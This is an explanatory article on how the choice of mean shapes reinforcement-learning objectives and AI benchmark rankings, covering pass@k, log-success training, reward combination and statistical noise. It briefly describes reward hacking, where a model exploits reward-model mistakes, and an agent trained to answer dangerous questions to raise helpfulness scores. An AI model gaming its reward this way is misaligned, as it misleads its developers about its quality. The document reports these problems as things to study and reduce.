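The more runs an agent has, the worse its worst run is likely to be. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of ruin, the chance that at least one goes broke is 49 per cent with three runs and 67 per cent with five. Backlund and Petersson noted this problem with their human player, who had the best "worst run" but played only once.

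The table should still include the arithmetic mean for owners who will divide their money among many agents, provided the agents' luck is independent. Five runs on the same matches can't establish that independence, so the tester should also report how many separate seasons, markets or simulated worlds the runs covered. It would also help to report the typical share of its balance that each agent risked, so readers could see whether the winner predicted better or just bet more.

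## Choosing a reward for training: sums, products and logarithms

The choice of average affects how agents rank, and in training it also affects what they learn to do. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer has to decide how to combine rewards across steps, attempts and tasks.

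### Expected reward and exponential utility

The usual objective is expected total reward, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, averaged over runs. Variance does not affect it. If one strategy always earns 4.9 points and another earns 0 or 10 with equal chance, training favours the second, because its average is 5.

A developer who cares about variance can use exponential utility instead. For a total reward R, the objective is

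(1/β) × log(average of e^(βR))

*A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) calls this the most common utility function in reinforcement learning. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits earlier work by Howard and Matheson in 1972 and Mihatsch and Neuneier in 2002. When β is small, it has a simple approximation:

1. e^(βR) is close to 1 + βR + β²R²/2. Its average is 1 + β × (average of R) + (β²/2) × (average of R²).
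2. Since log(1 + y) is close to y − y²/2, the logarithm of that average is about β × (average of R) + (β²/2) × (variance of R).
3. Dividing by β gives

objective ≈ average of R + (β/2) × variance of R

A negative β penalises variance and a positive β rewards it. With β = −0.1, the gamble between 0 and 10 points is worth 3.8, so training favours the sure 4.9. With β = 0.1, the gamble is worth 6.2. The objective approaches the best possible reward as β becomes large and positive, and the worst possible reward as β becomes large and negative.

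A geometric mean penalizes a given variance less as the mean rises, while exponential utility penalizes it equally at every mean. Under exponential utility, a swing of 10 points matters as much to an agent with 5,000 points as to one with 50. Exponential utility can therefore suit rewards that add up, but it poorly suits an agent whose stakes grow with its wealth.

Sensitivity to risk also makes learning harder. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the reward an agent loses while learning can grow exponentially with the length of the task and the size of β, whether β is positive or negative. Without sensitivity to risk, the loss grows only polynomially with length. Another difficulty, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), is that the best action in a given situation can change over time. If later rewards count for less, so does their variance,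 so an agent should give risk more weight early in a run than late.

### Which tasks each objective favours

Many training tasks are pass or fail. On any one of them, attitude to risk makes no difference, because a higher success rate p is always better. But the same parameters are trained on all the tasks, so the choice of objective determines which tasks matter most. An objective's weight on a task is the rate at which the objective rises with that task's p. The table uses k = 8 for both pass@k, which requires at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed.

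| Objective, averaged over tasks | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log success rate | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.05 |
| pass@k | k(1 − p)^(k−1) | 7.5 | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| pass^k | k·p^(k−1) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| Minus log failure rate | 1/(1 − p) | 1.01 | 2 | 20 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | (e^β − 1) / (β(1 + p(e^β − 1))) | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

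Only the ratios within a row matter, because the developer can rescale all the weights by changing the size of the training steps. Log success and pass@8 give more weight to hard tasks, while pass^8 gives more to nearly mastered ones. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a task from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Its weight is the geometric mean of 1/p and 1/(1 − p), so very hard and very easy tasks get more weight than those in between.

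The effect on a task also depends on how easily training can change p. In a simple model where p is a logistic function of one adjustable number, a small change in that number moves p in proportion to p(1 − p). Multiplying the weights by this factor shows where each objective pushes hardest:

- average success, on tasks the agent solves half the time
- pass@8, on tasks it solves one time in nine
- pass^8, on tasks it solves eight times in nine
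- log success, on the hardest tasks, as long as it sometimes solves them.

A developer who wants a high pass^8 therefore can't simply train on it from the start. A task with a 10 per cent success rate has a weight of less than one in a million, so training would barely improve performance on it.

### How log success combines pass@k for every k

The logarithm of a success rate can be written as an infinite series:

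log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Raising log p therefore means raising every pass@k, each with weight 1/k. The derivatives with respect to p match. The derivative of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), and dividing it by k and summing over all k gives the geometric series 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/p, the derivative of log p.

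*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the series to relate two kinds of training. Keeping only the first term, p − 1, gives ordinary training on average success. Keeping all the terms gives maximum likelihood, the standard method in supervised learning, which maximises the log probability of the correct answers. *RL2ML* (2026) writes the version with T terms as pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@T/T. *From Language to Programs* (2017) had already compared average success with log success for models that turn language into programs.

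The same algebra applies to reliability, with success and failure swapped. Minus the log of the failure rate equals p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …, which is the sum of pass^k/k over all k. Unlike pass^8, this objective gives hard tasks a weight of about 1, so they don't drop out of training.

### Why the logarithm needs a success rate

Taking the logarithm of each result doesn't have this effect. A success scores log 1 = 0, while a failure scores log 0, which is minus infinity. If the developer replaces zero with a floor of 0.01, a failure scores −4.6 and the expected reward is −4.6 × (1 − p). Every task then has the same weight, 4.6, so the result is ordinary training with larger steps.

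The logarithm has to apply to the success rate, which the algorithm can estimate only from several attempts at the same task. Suppose c of N attempts succeed. Before any adjustment to reduce noise, ordinary training gives each success a weight of 1/N. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, gives each success a weight of 1/c and skips the task if c = 0. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, MaxRL therefore gives it 16 times as much weight as ordinary training does. If all 16 succeed, the two methods give each success the same weight.

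On average, this gives a task the weight

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

which corresponds exactly to the first N terms of the series. At p = 0.01 the weight is 15 with 16 attempts, 72 with 128 attempts, and approaches 100 as N grows. In ordinary training, extra attempts only reduce noise, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log success. A task on which every attempt fails still teaches nothing. At p = 0.01, this happens to 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts.

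### Experiments with log success

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tests MaxRL on image classification, where the researchers could calculate the exact log probability of each correct answer. With enough attempts, MaxRL closely matched exact maximum likelihood training. Training on average success made almost no progress, because correct guesses were rare at the start.

In a second experiment, a model with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes and never saw the same maze twice. The researchers varied the number of attempts per maze from 4 to 128. At every value of k they tested, MaxRL with 4 attempts beat average-success training with 128, and MaxRL with 16 attempts beat GRPO with 128.

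MaxRL was slower at first when used to train a 360-million-parameter language model repeatedly on one set of school maths problems. The other methods reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. By then, the other methods' pass@k had fallen sharply.

The largest experiment trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems with 16 attempts each. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. It also beat both GRPO and the untrained model on pass@k in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

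These results don't establish that MaxRL makes a model more consistent. GRPO pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL left more of them in between. Pass^2 equals twice pass@1 minus pass@2, so a model trained with MaxRL has a higher pass^2 than one trained with GRPO only if its lead on pass@1 is more than half its lead on pass@2.

Ordinary training doesn't always lower pass@k either. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised the smaller Qwen3 model's pass@1 from 19.2 to 42.6 per cent and its pass@32 from 62.7 to 69.4, though this was a single training run. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that GRPO and two other algorithms raised pass@k for agents that act over several turns. Whether training lowers pass@k may depend on the model and on how large k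 is. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, found that GRPO lowered pass@k for three Qwen models only when k was above 256, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B at a k of 32.

### Training on pass@k

An algorithm that trains directly on pass@k has to reward attempts as a group. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) sample 16 attempts at each task and give a wrong attempt partial credit, equal to the chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, chosen at random, include a success. A varied set of attempts can therefore earn more than 16 similar ones with the same average success. The method then subtracts a baseline to reduce noise.

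They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on each objective three times. The table gives average percentages on new problems. The last column is 2 × pass@1 − pass@2.

| Test | Training objective | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@16 | Implied pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | pass@1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 42.6 | 19.1 |
| Maths | pass@8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 48.4 | 14.6 |
| Code | pass@1 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 33.4 |
| Code | pass@8 | 35.8 | 44.4 | 71.9 | 27.1 |

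Training on pass@8 raised pass@16 by up to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by less than two points. However, it also lowered the chance of succeeding twice in a row by 4.5 points on maths and 6.3 on code. The model trained on pass@8 is therefore the better choice only for someone who can check the answers.

The trade-off disappeared on harder tasks. On visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, training on pass@1 stalled at a pass@1 of 2 per cent, while training on pass@8 reached 27 per cent. The model had to find some solutions before it could learn to produce them reliably. Walder and Karkhanis also trained on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then on pass@1, which kept most of the gain in pass@k without lowering pass@1.

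Training for pass@k can lower pass@1 across a set of tasks, even though raising pass@k on any single task also raises its success rate p. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this conflict to the parameters that tasks share. A change that helps with a hard problem can slightly harm performance on many easy ones, and pass@k gives the easy ones almost no weight. In one measurement, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones, so a training step that raised pass@k would have lowered pass@1.

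Barakat and colleagues then trained a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters in five runs, using pass@8 as the reward. On 500 new problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent, while pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7 per cent. The parameter changes that would improve each measure were almost unrelated at the start of training, but they conflicted by step 125 and still did at the end.

Jiang and colleagues avoided most of this drawback by using exponential utility with a positive β. With β = 2, the hardest tasks get at most about seven times the weight of the easiest, so training doesn't ignore tasks that the model has nearly mastered. On one set of training problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 28.6 per cent and a pass@32 of 48.3 per cent with their method, compared with 26.6 and 45.3 per cent with GRPO. The best pass@k method in the comparison reached a pass@32 of 51.0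 per cent but a pass@1 of 26.2 per cent.

Even so, some problems were solved less reliably than with GRPO. Three per cent of problems went from always solved to solved between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, while only 1 per cent went the other way. Another 8 per cent went from never solved to solved up to 40 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent did the reverse. An operator who can't check results would notice the lost reliability more than the new solutions.

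None of these experiments trained on pass^k. *WRIT* (2026) reports pass^4 for agents that deal with users over several turns, but it trains them to imitate example runs. The results of Walder and Karkhanis suggest starting with an objective that favours hard tasks, then switching to pass^k or minus the log failure rate once the agent solves most tasks fairly often. The second stage would probably raise pass^k partly by giving up on tasks that are still hard.

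### Combining several reward signals

Developers often train on several signals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A weighted sum lets a gain on one signal offset a loss on another at a fixed rate, as an arithmetic mean does in an index of abilities. If an agent can easily raise its helpfulness score by answering dangerous questions, training may push it to answer them.

Multiplying the signals makes each one necessary, but gives the algorithm much less to learn from. If an agent passes each of three independent pass-or-fail checks in 10 per cent of attempts, the product is 1 in only one attempt in a thousand. In 98 per cent of groups of 16 attempts, the product is zero every time, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. The sum is zero every time in fewer than 1 per cent of groups.

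Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a middle way for graded signals. Their signals come from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the first:

probability = σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

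Wang and colleagues call an answer "good" on a property if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The reward for each property is log σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the reference's. This is the log of the probability that the answer is good on that property. If people judge the properties of a given answer independently, the sum of these rewards is the log of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

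Their example compares two answers:

| | Chance of being good on property A | Chance on property B | Sum of raw scores | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Uneven answer | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.4 | 0.45 |

The two answers tie on raw scores, but the log version favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8. This is because the slope of log σ for each property equals the chance that the answer is not yet good on that property. For the uneven answer, the slope is 0.55 on A and 0.01 on B, so training pushes 55 times as hard on A, the weak property. Far below the reference, the slope stays close to 1, so a very poor answer still gets a clear signal, which it wouldn't get from a product of small probabilities. Well above the reference, the signal almost vanishes.

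This flattening also limits reward hacking, in which a model exploits mistakes in the reward model. People would hardly notice if an answer's chance of being good rose from 0.99 to 0.999, but that change multiplies the weight training gives the answer by ten with raw scores, compared with 1.01 with the log version.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, then counted how often its answers beat the starting model's median on both properties. The log version did better than the best of nine weighted sums, however far training moved the model from its starting point, and it produced more balanced scores. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 answers, so at least part of its advantage came from how it combines scores. However, the judge in these comparisons was trained on the same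 preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

The results depend heavily on the reference score. In tests on helpfulness alone, log σ with the same reference score for every question gave worse results than raw scores. Wang and colleagues got their gains by estimating a separate reference for each question from the starting model's answers. For harmlessness alone, they used a polite refusal as the reference.

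A product of scores and the sum of their logarithms rank any two answers in the same order, but they can favour different models when training averages over many answers. Suppose one model's answers always have a 0.25 chance of being good on everything, while another's have a 0.6 chance half the time and a 0.01 chance otherwise. The second model has the higher average probability, 0.305, so training on the product favours it. Training on the logarithm favours the first, because the logarithm heavily penalises the answers with a 0.01 chance. Averaging the logarithms therefore suits a developer who worries about rare bad answers.

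### Rewards that compound

When results are amounts of money that carry over, it is right to take the logarithm of each one, as KellyBench does by using the daily change in log wealth as its reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, used the coin toss from Peters's work to test how much difference this makes. On each toss, the bettor gains 50 per cent of the stake or loses 40 per cent. An agent starting with 100 chose what share of its wealth to stake each time. After training with PPO, a standard algorithm, it played 100 games of 1,000 tosses.

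| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Even the best of these medians is well below the roughly 49,800 that an agent would get by always staking a quarter of its wealth, the Kelly fraction. In some training runs with transformed rewards, the agent learned not to bet at all. When Baumann and colleagues ran the first agent a million times, its mean wealth rose to about 48,000. Ordinary training had found a strategy with high expected wealth, but the gains were so rare that most did not appear in 100 games.

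Exponential utility didn't solve the problem. With a negative β, the agent always learned to stake nothing. The expected gain in this game grows in proportion to wealth, but the variance grows with the square of wealth, so a fixed penalty on variance eventually outweighs any gain. With a positive β, the numbers soon became too large for the computer.

With the learned transformation, the developer doesn't need to know in advance whether rewards add or multiply. The algorithm measures how the typical size of a change in total reward depends on the total so far, then rescales the total so that changes are about the same size at every level. If the changes don't depend on the total, the rescaling leaves the total unchanged and the agent maximises the ordinary sum. If they grow in proportion to the total, the rescaling produces a logarithm.

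Baumann and colleagues also tried the transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. It helped slightly when an agent had to balance a pole twice as long as in training. When one segment of a robot arm was lengthened, only the agent trained with the transformation could still reach its targets. The tests were small, with five runs each. The method needs complete runs before it can update the agent, and it uses only the total reward, not the agent's situation.

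Some problems that look like compounding can be solved just by summing rewards over a longer period. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a direct route, which earns 90 points a trip but carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction each time, or a safe route, which earns 80. The direct route looks better on a single trip, with an average of 89 points. But a robot that always takes it earns an average of only 8,910 points before it is destroyed, while one that takes the safe route can keep earning.

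The points in this example add up, so expected total reward already gives the right answer, the safe route, if the developer counts at least 23 trips. The direct route has the higher expected total only if the developer counts fewer trips or discounts each later trip by more than about 8 per cent relative to the one before.

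## Testing whether the ranking depends on the average

Before publishing a ranking, an evaluator should check whether another mean would change the order, whether the gaps between agents exceed the noise, and how easily a developer could push a chosen model to the top.

### Recomputing the ranking under other means

The first check reuses the existing scores, so it takes almost no extra work. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to its own benchmark, which measures how well 26 language models handle long texts. Each model gets one score for basic operations such as finding a passage, one for applied work such as understanding code, and one for mixed realistic tasks. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table compares the resulting ranking with the rankings produced by other types of mean. A rank correlation of 1 indicates that two rankings are identical.

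| Replacement for the harmonic mean | Rank correlation, texts up to 128,000 tokens | Largest move | Rank correlation, texts up to 1 million tokens | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 2 places | 0.999 | 1 place |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 places | 0.997 | 1 place |
| Minimum | 0.945 | 7 places | 0.988 | 2 places |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the harmonic mean is a cautious default rather than a critical assumption. This is fair for the ranking as a whole, because the models differ so much that most changes of mean can't reorder them. Their overall scores on the longer texts range from 16 to 71. The choice of text lengths matters more. When the benchmark includes texts of up to a million tokens instead of stopping at 128,000, seven models move by at least two places, and GPT-5.2 falls from fourth to eighth.

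Their check changes only the last step of the calculation, and they still take arithmetic means within each category. On the shorter texts, GPT-5.2's four applied scores range from 41 for code to about 96 for learning from examples, with an arithmetic mean of 64 and a harmonic mean of 57. An evaluator who wants weak abilities to count more should therefore try other means at every level.

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ranking models by total energy and by geometric mean also gave nearly the same order, although the two methods weight the seven benchmarks very differently. A coding benchmark typically accounts for over a quarter of a model's total energy and an instruction-following benchmark for 3 to 5 per cent, while the geometric mean weights them equally. The rankings presumably match so closely because a model that uses a lot of energy on one benchmark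 tends to use a lot on the others.

### Why first place can still be unsettled

The usual rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moves. With 26 models, swapping the top two lowers ρ only to 0.9993. Even if the fourth model jumped to first and the top three each dropped a place, ρ would be 0.996. A correlation of 0.995 therefore doesn't show that the leader stays the same.

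Suppose agent A scores 90, 90 and 60 on three abilities, agent B scores 79 on all three, and 18 other agents are far behind, in the same order under every mean. Agent A leads 80 to 79 on the arithmetic mean, and agent B leads 79 to 78.6 on the geometric mean. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.998, but a buyer who wants the best agent would choose a different one from each.

A useful test is to find the power-mean exponent at which two leading agents swap places, which is about 0.27 for A and B. If one agent scores at least as high as another on every component, no power mean can rank it lower, so the evaluator needs to check only pairs in which each agent scores higher on at least one component.

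The *ATLAS* results contain a similar swap. These are the top three models on texts of up to a million tokens:

| Model | Basic | Applied | Mixed | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2 | 64.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 56.3 |

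GPT-5.5 ranks second on the arithmetic mean and third on the others, with Gemini overtaking it as the exponent falls below about 0.2. Gemini replaces Claude in first place under the minimum. The published 95 per cent intervals extend about 1.4 points either side of each harmonic mean, so the order of Gemini and GPT-5.5 is uncertain under every mean.

### The logarithm of a success rate near zero

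Averaging logarithms adds a problem of its own. A tester doesn't know an agent's true success rate p on a task, only the share of n runs that succeeded. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that share is too low on average, and the approximation used earlier for the geometric mean shows by how much:

average log of the observed rate ≈ log p − (1 − p)/(2np)

The standard deviation of the log is about √((1 − p)/(np)). Both the bias and the noise grow as p gets smaller.

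The approximation fails near zero because the observed rate may be exactly zero. If an agent solves a task 5 per cent of the time, the chance of no success in ten runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The next table gives exact results for ten runs when the evaluator replaces zeros with 1 per cent. The typical estimate is the average log converted back to a rate, and the last column expresses one standard deviation of the log as a factor.

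| True success rate | Chance of no success | Typical estimate | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2.7% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 47% | 1.5 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 89% | 1.1 |

An observed success rate is noisiest for tasks that the agent solves half the time, but its logarithm is noisiest for tasks that the agent almost never solves. A geometric mean averages these logarithms, so switching to it from an arithmetic mean gives the most influence to the rarely solved tasks, where the measurements are least reliable.

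The estimate for the hardest task also depends on the floor, and would be 0.01 per cent with a floor of one in a million and 7 per cent with a floor of 5 per cent. Adding more tasks of the same difficulty doesn't remove the bias, because each one pushes the average in the same direction. More runs of each task do reduce it. With 59 runs, the chance of seeing no success on a task with a 5 per cent success rate falls below 5 per cent.

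*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero when every run fails, but this doesn't establish that the agent can never succeed. Error bars based on that estimate can therefore hide this uncertainty. After ten failures in ten runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

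### How much scores vary between runs

Noise also affects ordinary success rates. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. They tested each model with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two settings for random sampling, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times.

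The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even with random sampling switched off, one combination's runs scored between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent, with an average of 22.3. Small differences in computation remain and can grow. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. After the file search it put its repair in the wrong place, but after the directory search it solved the task.

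Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs, and δ the true difference between two agents. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. With the median σ of 1.5 points, this is 2 runs for a difference of five points, 9 for two points and 36 for one point. A gain of two points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of progress. Smaller benchmarks are noisier still. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, σ would be about 4.7 points.

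Even 36 runs would establish only which agent is better on these 500 tasks. A firm with other repairs to make also has to account for chance in the benchmark's selection of tasks.

### Separating the luck of the tasks from the luck of the runs

Milletarì and Kundu model both kinds of luck. They treat the benchmark's M tasks as a random sample from a larger population and assume N independent runs of each. The variance of the average success rate is then

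τ²/M + v/(MN)

where τ² is the variance across tasks and v is the variance across runs. More tasks shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second.

A simulation ran 20 tasks 20 times each, with the tasks' success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third as much. An evaluator who made this mistake would often declare a winner based on noise.

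With the same spread of difficulty, the formula shows how best to use 400 runs:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 80 | 5 | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Running each of 400 tasks once is best for an arithmetic mean. But a single run per task can't measure consistency, and every failure would count as a zero in a geometric mean. Evaluators should therefore choose the average before deciding how to divide the testing budget.

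A published error bar may cover only one source of uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu used 104 banking tasks from ThinkingBox to compare the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training. Its success rate rose from 47.9 to 62.4 per cent, and they give a standard error of 1.2 points for the gain. Run-to-run noise alone would produce a standard error of about this size with 20 runs per task, so theirs seems to apply only to these 104 tasks, not to banking tasks in general.

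The improvement also depends on the summary statistic. Across all five kinds of business task in the benchmark, the two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 or pass@20. The training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

### Resampling by task

For a complicated summary, an evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling instead of deriving a formula:

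1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn task together, and use the same draw for every agent.
3. Recalculate every agent's summary number from the start, including floors and weights, and rank the agents.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often each agent comes first.

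Keeping a task's runs together prevents the evaluator from counting repeated runs as new tasks. If several tasks share a document or a code base, the evaluator should draw them as a group, because an agent may do well or badly on all of them. Using the same tasks for every agent in each draw prevents an easy draw from favoring one agent.

Suppose A leads B by 2 points on 100 tasks, and the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The standard error of the lead is 20/√100 = 2 points, so A finishes ahead in about 84 per cent of draws. With the same lead and spread on 400 tasks, A would finish ahead in about 98 per cent.

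Resampling also shows when a geometric mean depends heavily on one task. For example, an agent might succeed in 90 per cent of runs on nine tasks and never on the tenth. With a floor of 1 per cent, its geometric mean is 57 per cent. The mean rises to 90 per cent in the 35 per cent of draws that omit the failed task, and falls to 37 per cent in the 19 per cent that include it twice. In the same draws, the arithmetic mean only varies between 90 and 72 per cent. However, resampling can't correct the bias in the logarithms, because a task with no successes in the data has none in any draw.

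The energy study used a similar method to test its list of efficient models, those that no other model beat on both score and energy. It varied the scores and energy figures in 2,000 draws. Eighteen of the 21 models stayed on the list in at least 85 per cent of the draws, but one model in a near-tie stayed in only 49 per cent. Publishing these percentages shows readers which places on the list are secure.

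### How many datasets it takes to reach first place

A developer can also improve a model's rank by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to rank a given model first. It assumes that training produces a perfect score on the chosen datasets and changes nothing else.

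They compare four rules:

- With the arithmetic mean, the developer picks the datasets with the most room for improvement, until the total gain covers the gap to the leader.
- With the median, the developer has to bring about half of the model's scores up to the best rival's median.
- With pairwise majority, the model has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.
- With mean win rate, each dataset counts the share of models that the model matches or beats, and the average of these shares has to be the highest.

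They applied the rules to MMLU, a set of 57 subject tests with results for 22 models, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models. The table gives the median number of datasets needed to promote a model, with each model considered in turn.

| Rule | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
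| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The arithmetic mean is easy to exploit because a perfect score on one dataset makes up for a poor score on another. Suppose a model scores 60 on each of 20 datasets, the leader scores 80 on each, and training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100. The developer could tie the leader on the arithmetic mean by training on ten datasets. Catching up would take 12 datasets with the geometric mean, 13 with the harmonic mean and all 20 with the minimum. With mean win rate, beating the leader by 20 points on a dataset counts no more than beating it by one.

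These results describe a typical model, but developers are probably most tempted to cheat when their model is already close to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority was the hardest rule to exploit for such models. Under that rule, 0.33 per cent of models could reach first place with five datasets or fewer, compared with 0.49 per cent under mean win rate and 0.98 per cent under the arithmetic mean.

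Counting datasets also does not reveal a weakness of the geometric mean. Suppose a model scores zero on one of 20 datasets and the evaluator uses a floor of one in a million. If the developer leaks one answer out of 100, that score rises to 1 per cent, which raises the geometric mean by 58 per cent and the arithmetic mean by 0.05 percentage points.

The assumptions favour the cheating developer, as Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge. Leaked questions may help only partly, and training on them can harm performance elsewhere.

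As in *fev-bench*, a model's mean win rate changes when someone adds another model to the benchmark, and this can reverse the order of two models. If A scores 90 and 40 on two tests and B scores 80 and 50, they tie. Adding a model that scores 85 and 30 puts A ahead, while adding one that scores 70 and 45 puts B ahead. HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, switched from mean win rate to mean score in 2025 partly for this reason. Pairwise majority avoids this problem but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

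### What to publish with the number

A reader needs six things to interpret a summary number:

- The question it answers, such as how many of a firm's support tickets the agent would resolve in a week.
- The mean and the weights at each level of averaging, and the order of the steps.
- The treatment of zeros, including any floor and whether a different floor would change the leader.
- The number of tasks and of runs per task, with the share of resamples in which the leader stays first.
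- Separate scores for anything that the average could hide, such as harm, or the ruin rate of an agent that manages money. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose withholding approval from an agent that misses a minimum safety standard, however high its average performance.
- The ranking under one alternative mean, which the evaluator should choose before seeing the results.
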